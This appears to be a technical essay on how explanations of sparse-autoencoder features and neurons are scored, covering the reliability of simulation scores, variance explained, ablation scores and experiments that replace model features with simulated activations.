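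They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score on every draw, and a value below 0.5 counts as poor. The estimate for the simulation score was −0.021 on Pythia-160M and −0.049 on Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model. The true share can't be negative, but an estimate of it can. By these estimates, a feature's score on one draw doesn't help predict its score on the next.

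For one feature, the correlation score varied widely even when the explanation did not change. Three of the five draws had the same printed explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but their correlation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The detection score was 0.65 each time.

The simulation score in this experiment may be a correlation over texts rather than the usual correlation over tokens. Van der Ben and colleagues define it over tokens, but the prompt they print is a request for a single number per text. If they used that prompt, each score is computed from about as many pairs of numbers as there are texts. With ten unrelated pairs, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of 0.33. Within each draw, the scores for Pythia-160M had standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.35.

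The average score over all features also varied more between draws than chance can explain, from −0.124 to 0.522. With more than 200 features, independent draws should give averages within a few hundredths of each other. The five draws also ranked in the same order on both models. A shared random seed could be responsible. If each draw picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts, an easy or difficult selection would affect all features at once.

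These shared shifts lower the intraclass correlation because they are treated as disagreement about individual features. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that removing the shifts would raise the correlation to about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B, which are both still poor.

The draw's 59% share of the variance on Pythia-160M is also less certain than it looks, because a table in the paper's appendix gives 50%, with a confidence interval from 46% to 54%. The share for Apertus-8B is 47%. The draw is the largest source of variance the paper measured for this score by any of these figures.

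### How much text is enough

Averaging over several draws makes a score more reliable. If one draw has a reliability of $\rho$, the average of $n$ draws has

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With the recalculated values, it would take about seven draws on Pythia-160M and 23 on Apertus-8B to reach 0.5, the lowest value van der Ben and colleagues accept. Each draw has ten strongly activating texts, so that means 70 to 230 texts per feature. Reaching 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability, would take three times as many. These estimates apply to ranking features, and they could be far too high for a simulator that predicts every token.

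For comparing autoencoders, the average score over a few hundred features is more important than any single feature's score. But the averages also need repeated draws, since they varied by more than 0.6 between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend rerunning an evaluation on several draws before interpreting its scores, and reporting the corpus, the rule for choosing examples, the number of draws and at least one measure of stability.

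This evidence doesn't include a tested sample size for weak activations in sparse features. The number of tokens matters less than the number of weak firings and potential false alarms among them. If a uniform sample contains $k$ weak firings on average, the estimated number in the whole text is typically off by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 32% for ten firings. In the constructed feature, finding ten weak firings takes about 1,250 random tokens. If weak firings were a hundred times rarer, it would take 125,000. It therefore makes more sense to choose weak firings by their activation and weight them to match their share of the whole text. A small model that searches for texts matching the explanation could find likely false alarms, as SigLIP does for images.

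## Variance explained and putting simulated activations back into the model

A simulator that predicts ten times the true activation on every token has a Pearson correlation of 1. But the size of the predictions matters in a stricter test of an explanation, where we replace the real activations in the model with the simulated ones and see how well the model still works.

### Variance explained

Variance explained, or $R^2$, compares the squared error of the predictions with the squared error of predicting the average activation every time:

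$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (a_t-p_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the average score 0. Worse ones have a negative score, with no lower limit.

Simulators usually answer on an arbitrary scale, such as 0 to 10, so the predictions need rescaling first. The straight-line rescaling $c\,p_t + d$ with the smallest squared error has

$$c = r\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_p}, \qquad d = \bar a - c\,\bar p$$

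where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_p$ are the standard deviations of the activations and the predictions. The rescaled predictions have a variance of $r^2\sigma_a^2$, and the errors have the remaining $(1-r^2)\sigma_a^2$, so $R^2$ is exactly $r^2$.

For the 10,000-token example, the results (again arithmetic on invented numbers) are:

| Predictions | A: the peaks | B: all firings, no strengths | C: the weak activations |
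|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every covered token | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 10 on every covered token | 0.96 | −2.13 | −3.09 |
| Best linear rescaling | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Without rescaling, the score depends heavily on a number that is not in the explanation. With rescaling, A is again far ahead of B, and the peaks dominate as much as before because the errors are still squared. Variance explained therefore does not correct the neglect of weak activations. It even makes A look more complete relative to B, because squaring the correlations of 0.98 and 0.61 widens the gap between them.

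Rescaling can also hide a mistake. If the predictions are exactly backwards, $r$ is −1 and $c$ is negative, but $R^2$ is still 1. Anyone who reports $r^2$ should therefore check the sign of $r$.

*NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining neurons with several meanings, reports $r$ itself, which keeps the sign.

### OpenAI's ablation score

OpenAI needed rescaled predictions in 2023 because it also tested explanations by putting simulated activations back into GPT-2. Oikarinen and Weng give OpenAI's calibration formula, which is the linear rescaling above. Because of the factor $r$, the calibrated predictions stay close to the neuron's average when the simulator's predictions have almost no correlation with the neuron's activations.

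The ablation score then compares two replacements. One puts the calibrated simulation $s(x)$ in place of the neuron's activation, and the other puts in its average $\mu$. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\left(m(x, n=s(x))\,\Vert\,m(x)\right)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\left(m(x, n=\mu)\,\Vert\,m(x)\right)\right]}$$

$m(x)$ is the model's normal set of probabilities for the next token, and the other two terms in $m$ are its probabilities after each replacement. AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over the tokens of the text. It measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. As in Oikarinen and Weng's test on image classifiers, a perfect simulation scores 1 and the average activation scores 0.

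Atkinson and Feucht call this OpenAI's gold standard. It required a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy. They give no figure for how closely the two measures matched. According to Oikarinen and Weng, most of OpenAI's explanations had ablation scores very close to 0 on random text.

Low correlations should give low ablation scores. For small changes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's probabilities. If that change is proportional to the error in the activation, by the same factor on every token, the ablation score is approximately $R^2$, which equals $r^2$ after calibration. A correlation of 0.15, about the average for OpenAI's neurons on top-and-random text, would then give an ablation score of about 0.02.

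Oikarinen and Weng did find a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores in the image classifier ResNet-50. Their ablation score uses the absolute change in the classifier's loss instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If that change is proportional to the error, and replacing the activation with its average gives errors of the same general shape, the score should be about

$$1-\sqrt{1-r^2} \approx \frac{r^2}{2}$$

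For the weighted-sum explanations, whose average correlation is 0.377, the formula gives 0.074, and the measured value was 0.073. For a version of the method that uses ImageNet's own labels, the formula gives 0.044, and the measured value was 0.043. The formula underestimates the scores of the three older methods, which were between 0.014 and 0.022, probably in part because a few well-explained neurons raise the average of $r^2$ more than the average of $r$.

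So an ablation score of 0.073 is consistent with a correlation of 0.377. If ablation scores mostly follow $r^2$, they also help little in choosing between explanations A and B, because A would again score higher.

Those ablation scores use a scale and offset that Oikarinen and Weng tuned directly to preserve the classifier's loss. With OpenAI's formula, all five methods scored lower but ranked in the same order. The best method's score dropped from 0.073 to 0.060. The rescaling that best fits a neuron's activations evidently differs slightly from the one that best preserves the output.

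Even a high ablation score would not show whether the neuron is important, since both replacements could do very little damage. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested importance more directly. It treated each explanation of a GPT-2 neuron as a claim that the model uses the neuron to carry the stated concept, and tested that claim by intervening on the neuron. Even the most confident explanations had "little to no causal efficacy".

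### Replacing features with token patterns

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested how much of a model a whole set of explanations accounts for, which replacing one neuron at a time can't show. They simulated each feature of an autoencoder from its explanation, rebuilt the model's internal vector from the simulated values, and measured the model's loss.

Their explanations were the Neuron to Graph token patterns. They multiplied each simulated value $s$ by

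$$k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

which they estimated on a separate set of tokens. This is the factor that minimizes the squared error when no offset is allowed. Without an offset, a prediction of silence stays at exactly zero, which matters when thousands of features are silent at once.

For a yes/no prediction, $k$ is the average activation on the tokens that the explanation covers. It is 10 for explanation A and 2.8 for B. The explanation "the word 'stop'" predicts 1,000 firings, of which 100 are real, each of strength 1, so its $k$ is only 0.1. The model would receive 0.1 instead of 1 on each real firing, and 0.1 instead of 0 on each of the 900 false alarms. A replacement test therefore penalises the broad explanations that often passed the top-and-random sample. Gao and colleagues give this as an advantage of the test, which takes both precision and recall into account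 and gives recall more weight for features that fire often.

The experiment used layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The token patterns explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens did, and the loss was lower for larger and sparser autoencoders. These results are encouraging for the autoencoders, but they don't show how well English explanations would do.

The baseline can make a replacement look much better than it is. Setting the whole internal vector to zero does so much damage that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. When Gao and colleagues put the true reconstruction from their largest autoencoder into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss caused by zeroing the vector. By their preferred measure, however, the result was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

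### Replacing features with a language model's predictions

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M with English explanations. They first trained a transcoder, which has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a block's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active on any token.

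Llama 3 8B then read each feature's explanation and a passage, and rated how strongly the feature should fire on the last token. As with OpenAI's simulator, each prediction was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. One test on 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions.

Llama's raw predictions included high activations several orders of magnitude too often, and putting them into the model made it perform about as badly as a model that had barely been trained. Paulo and Belrose therefore used quantile normalization. For each feature, this replaces the highest prediction with the highest true activation, the second highest with the second highest, and so on, so that the predictions have the same distribution as the true activations. They measured the true distribution on 10 million tokens, but could make only 10,000 predictions per feature. Finally, they kept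 the 32 strongest predictions on each token and set the rest to zero.

The results are easiest to compare as the amount of training that would give an equally good model:

| What replaces the block | Equivalent share of Pythia's training data |
|---|---|
| The transcoder with its true activations | 25% |
| The transcoder with all activations simulated | 10–15% |
| Zero | about the same as simulated |

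Always predicting zero activation, which requires no explanation, was therefore almost as good as simulating every feature. When Paulo and Belrose simulated only some features, choosing those with the highest detection scores worked better than choosing at random, and choosing at random did more damage than zeroing. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe the attempt as having "mostly negative results".

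### False alarms on silent tokens

Paulo and Belrose blame false alarms. Specificity is the share of silent cases that a simulator correctly predicts as silent. Paulo and Belrose calculate that at 99% specificity, Llama would predict about 320 active features per token, ten times the true number. They observed a specificity of around 80%, which by the same arithmetic gives more than 6,500 false alarms per token, competing with at most 32 correct predictions for 32 places.

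The constructed feature shows how little is left of a correlation at this rate. Suppose that explanations A and B also produce false alarms on some of the 9,900 silent tokens, at the same strength as their correct predictions. After the best linear rescaling, the variance explained is:

| Specificity | A: the peaks | B: all firings, no strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
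| 80% | 0.006 | 0.014 |

With a false alarm rate of even 1%, A loses its lead, because it makes 99 false predictions of activation and only 20 correct ones. The peaks dominate Pearson correlation only if the simulator nearly always predicts no activation where the feature is inactive. When a real sparse feature is scored on all the text, this can be harder than predicting the peaks correctly.

Quantile normalization removed many false alarms by setting weak predictions to zero, but it also set many correct predictions to zero. The average feature fires on one token in 1,024, or about ten times in 10,000 passages, so only about the ten highest of Llama's 10,000 predictions can stay above zero. A correct prediction that ranks lower is also set to zero.

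The normalization may itself account for some of the poor result. It gives the predictions the same mean and variance as the true activations, however inaccurate they are, so the variance explained becomes

$$R^2 = 2r - 1$$

After quantile normalization, $R^2$ is negative whenever the correlation is below 0.5. OpenAI's calibration would instead shrink uncertain predictions and keep $R^2$ at $r^2$, which can't be worse than predicting the average. For a sparse feature, the average is nearly zero, so predicting it is almost the same as zeroing the feature. With a correlation of 0.3, simulated activations calibrated by OpenAI's method would therefore have somewhat lower squared error than zeroing, while quantile-normalized ones would have considerably higher squared error.

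Explanation B has this problem in the 10,000-token example. If tiny random differences in the simulator's predictions decide which firings get the 20 high values, B's $R^2$ is −0.25, even though it identifies every firing. The formula can't show how much Paulo and Belrose would have gained from shrinking, because it leaves out the later step that keeps 32 features per token, and squared error isn't the model's loss. But it does give a reason to try shrinking before concluding that the explanations themselves are no more useful than setting every activation to zero.

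They found that the normalization mattered. The simulated model did better than zeroing when they took the target distribution from the passages used to test the simulation, instead of from the 10 million tokens. This gives the simulator some information about the test, but only how strongly each feature fires overall, not where it fires. They expect that 100,000 predictions per feature would close the gap, but couldn't afford to check.

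### Do errors on peaks cost more?

The best defence of a score that depends mostly on peaks seems to come from the replacement tests. If a simulated activation is wrong by $e$, the rebuilt vector is wrong by $e$ times the feature's direction, so its squared error is proportional to $e^2$. For one feature considered alone, $R^2$ is exactly the share of the variance in its contribution that the predictions capture.

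The effect of errors in the vector on the model's output is another reason to square them, as long as they are small. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is roughly quadratic in small changes to the vector. The average increase in loss is too if the model's probabilities are accurate, because small errors help on some tokens and hurt on others, and their first-order effects cancel.

I think this is a good argument for the constructed feature if the purpose is to rebuild the model. It is weaker for real features, partly because their weak firings can be much more numerous. Parkhamchuk and Payne's figure of more than 98% means at least 49 weak firings for every strong one. If each of the 49 were a tenth as strong as the peak, they would supply a third of the summed squares. If each were a fifth as strong, they would supply two thirds, and an explanation of the peaks alone would have a Pearson correlation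 of only 0.58, low enough to reveal the omission. The argument therefore justifies ignoring weak activations only for features where their total contribution is small, which has to be measured for each feature.

For large errors, the effect on the model's output may also grow more slowly than the square of the error. Predicting 8 on a peak of 10 adds 4 to the squared error, more than missing three weak activations of 1. But if a strength of 8 is already enough to give "Gate" a high probability of coming next, the error at the peak changes the output very little. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum, so it can't keep growing with the squared error. In ResNet-50, the strongest tenth of images accounted for about a third of a neuron's total measured effect, which is a reason not to assume that peaks account for nearly all of the effect, although those measurements were of neurons and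 didn't square the effects.

Also, "weak" here means weak compared with the same feature's peaks. Suppose one feature has peaks of 100 and weak activations of 10, while another peaks at 5, and their directions have the same length. A weak activation of the first feature changes the model's internal vector twice as much as the strongest activation of the second, yet it counts only a hundredth as much as a peak in the first feature's correlation. A test that replaces all the features together accounts for these differences in size between features, which separate correlations ignore.

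Weak activations also seem to contain more than noise. In their 2026 paper, Paulo and Belrose showed a judge four texts that activate a feature, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and one that doesn't, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. When they judged 105 features themselves, they were right 64% of the time on average and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A language model did worse on weak activations than on strong ones but stayed clearly above chance, and for the most interpretable features it was right more than 75% of the time even on weak activations. This shows that people and models can recognise what many weak activations have in common, but it doesn't show that those activations affect the output.

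None of these replacement experiments separates the effect of peaks from that of weak firings. With a trained autoencoder, one could do so without explanations by setting only the weak firings to zero across all features, then only the peaks, and comparing the increase in loss with the share of squared activation removed each time.
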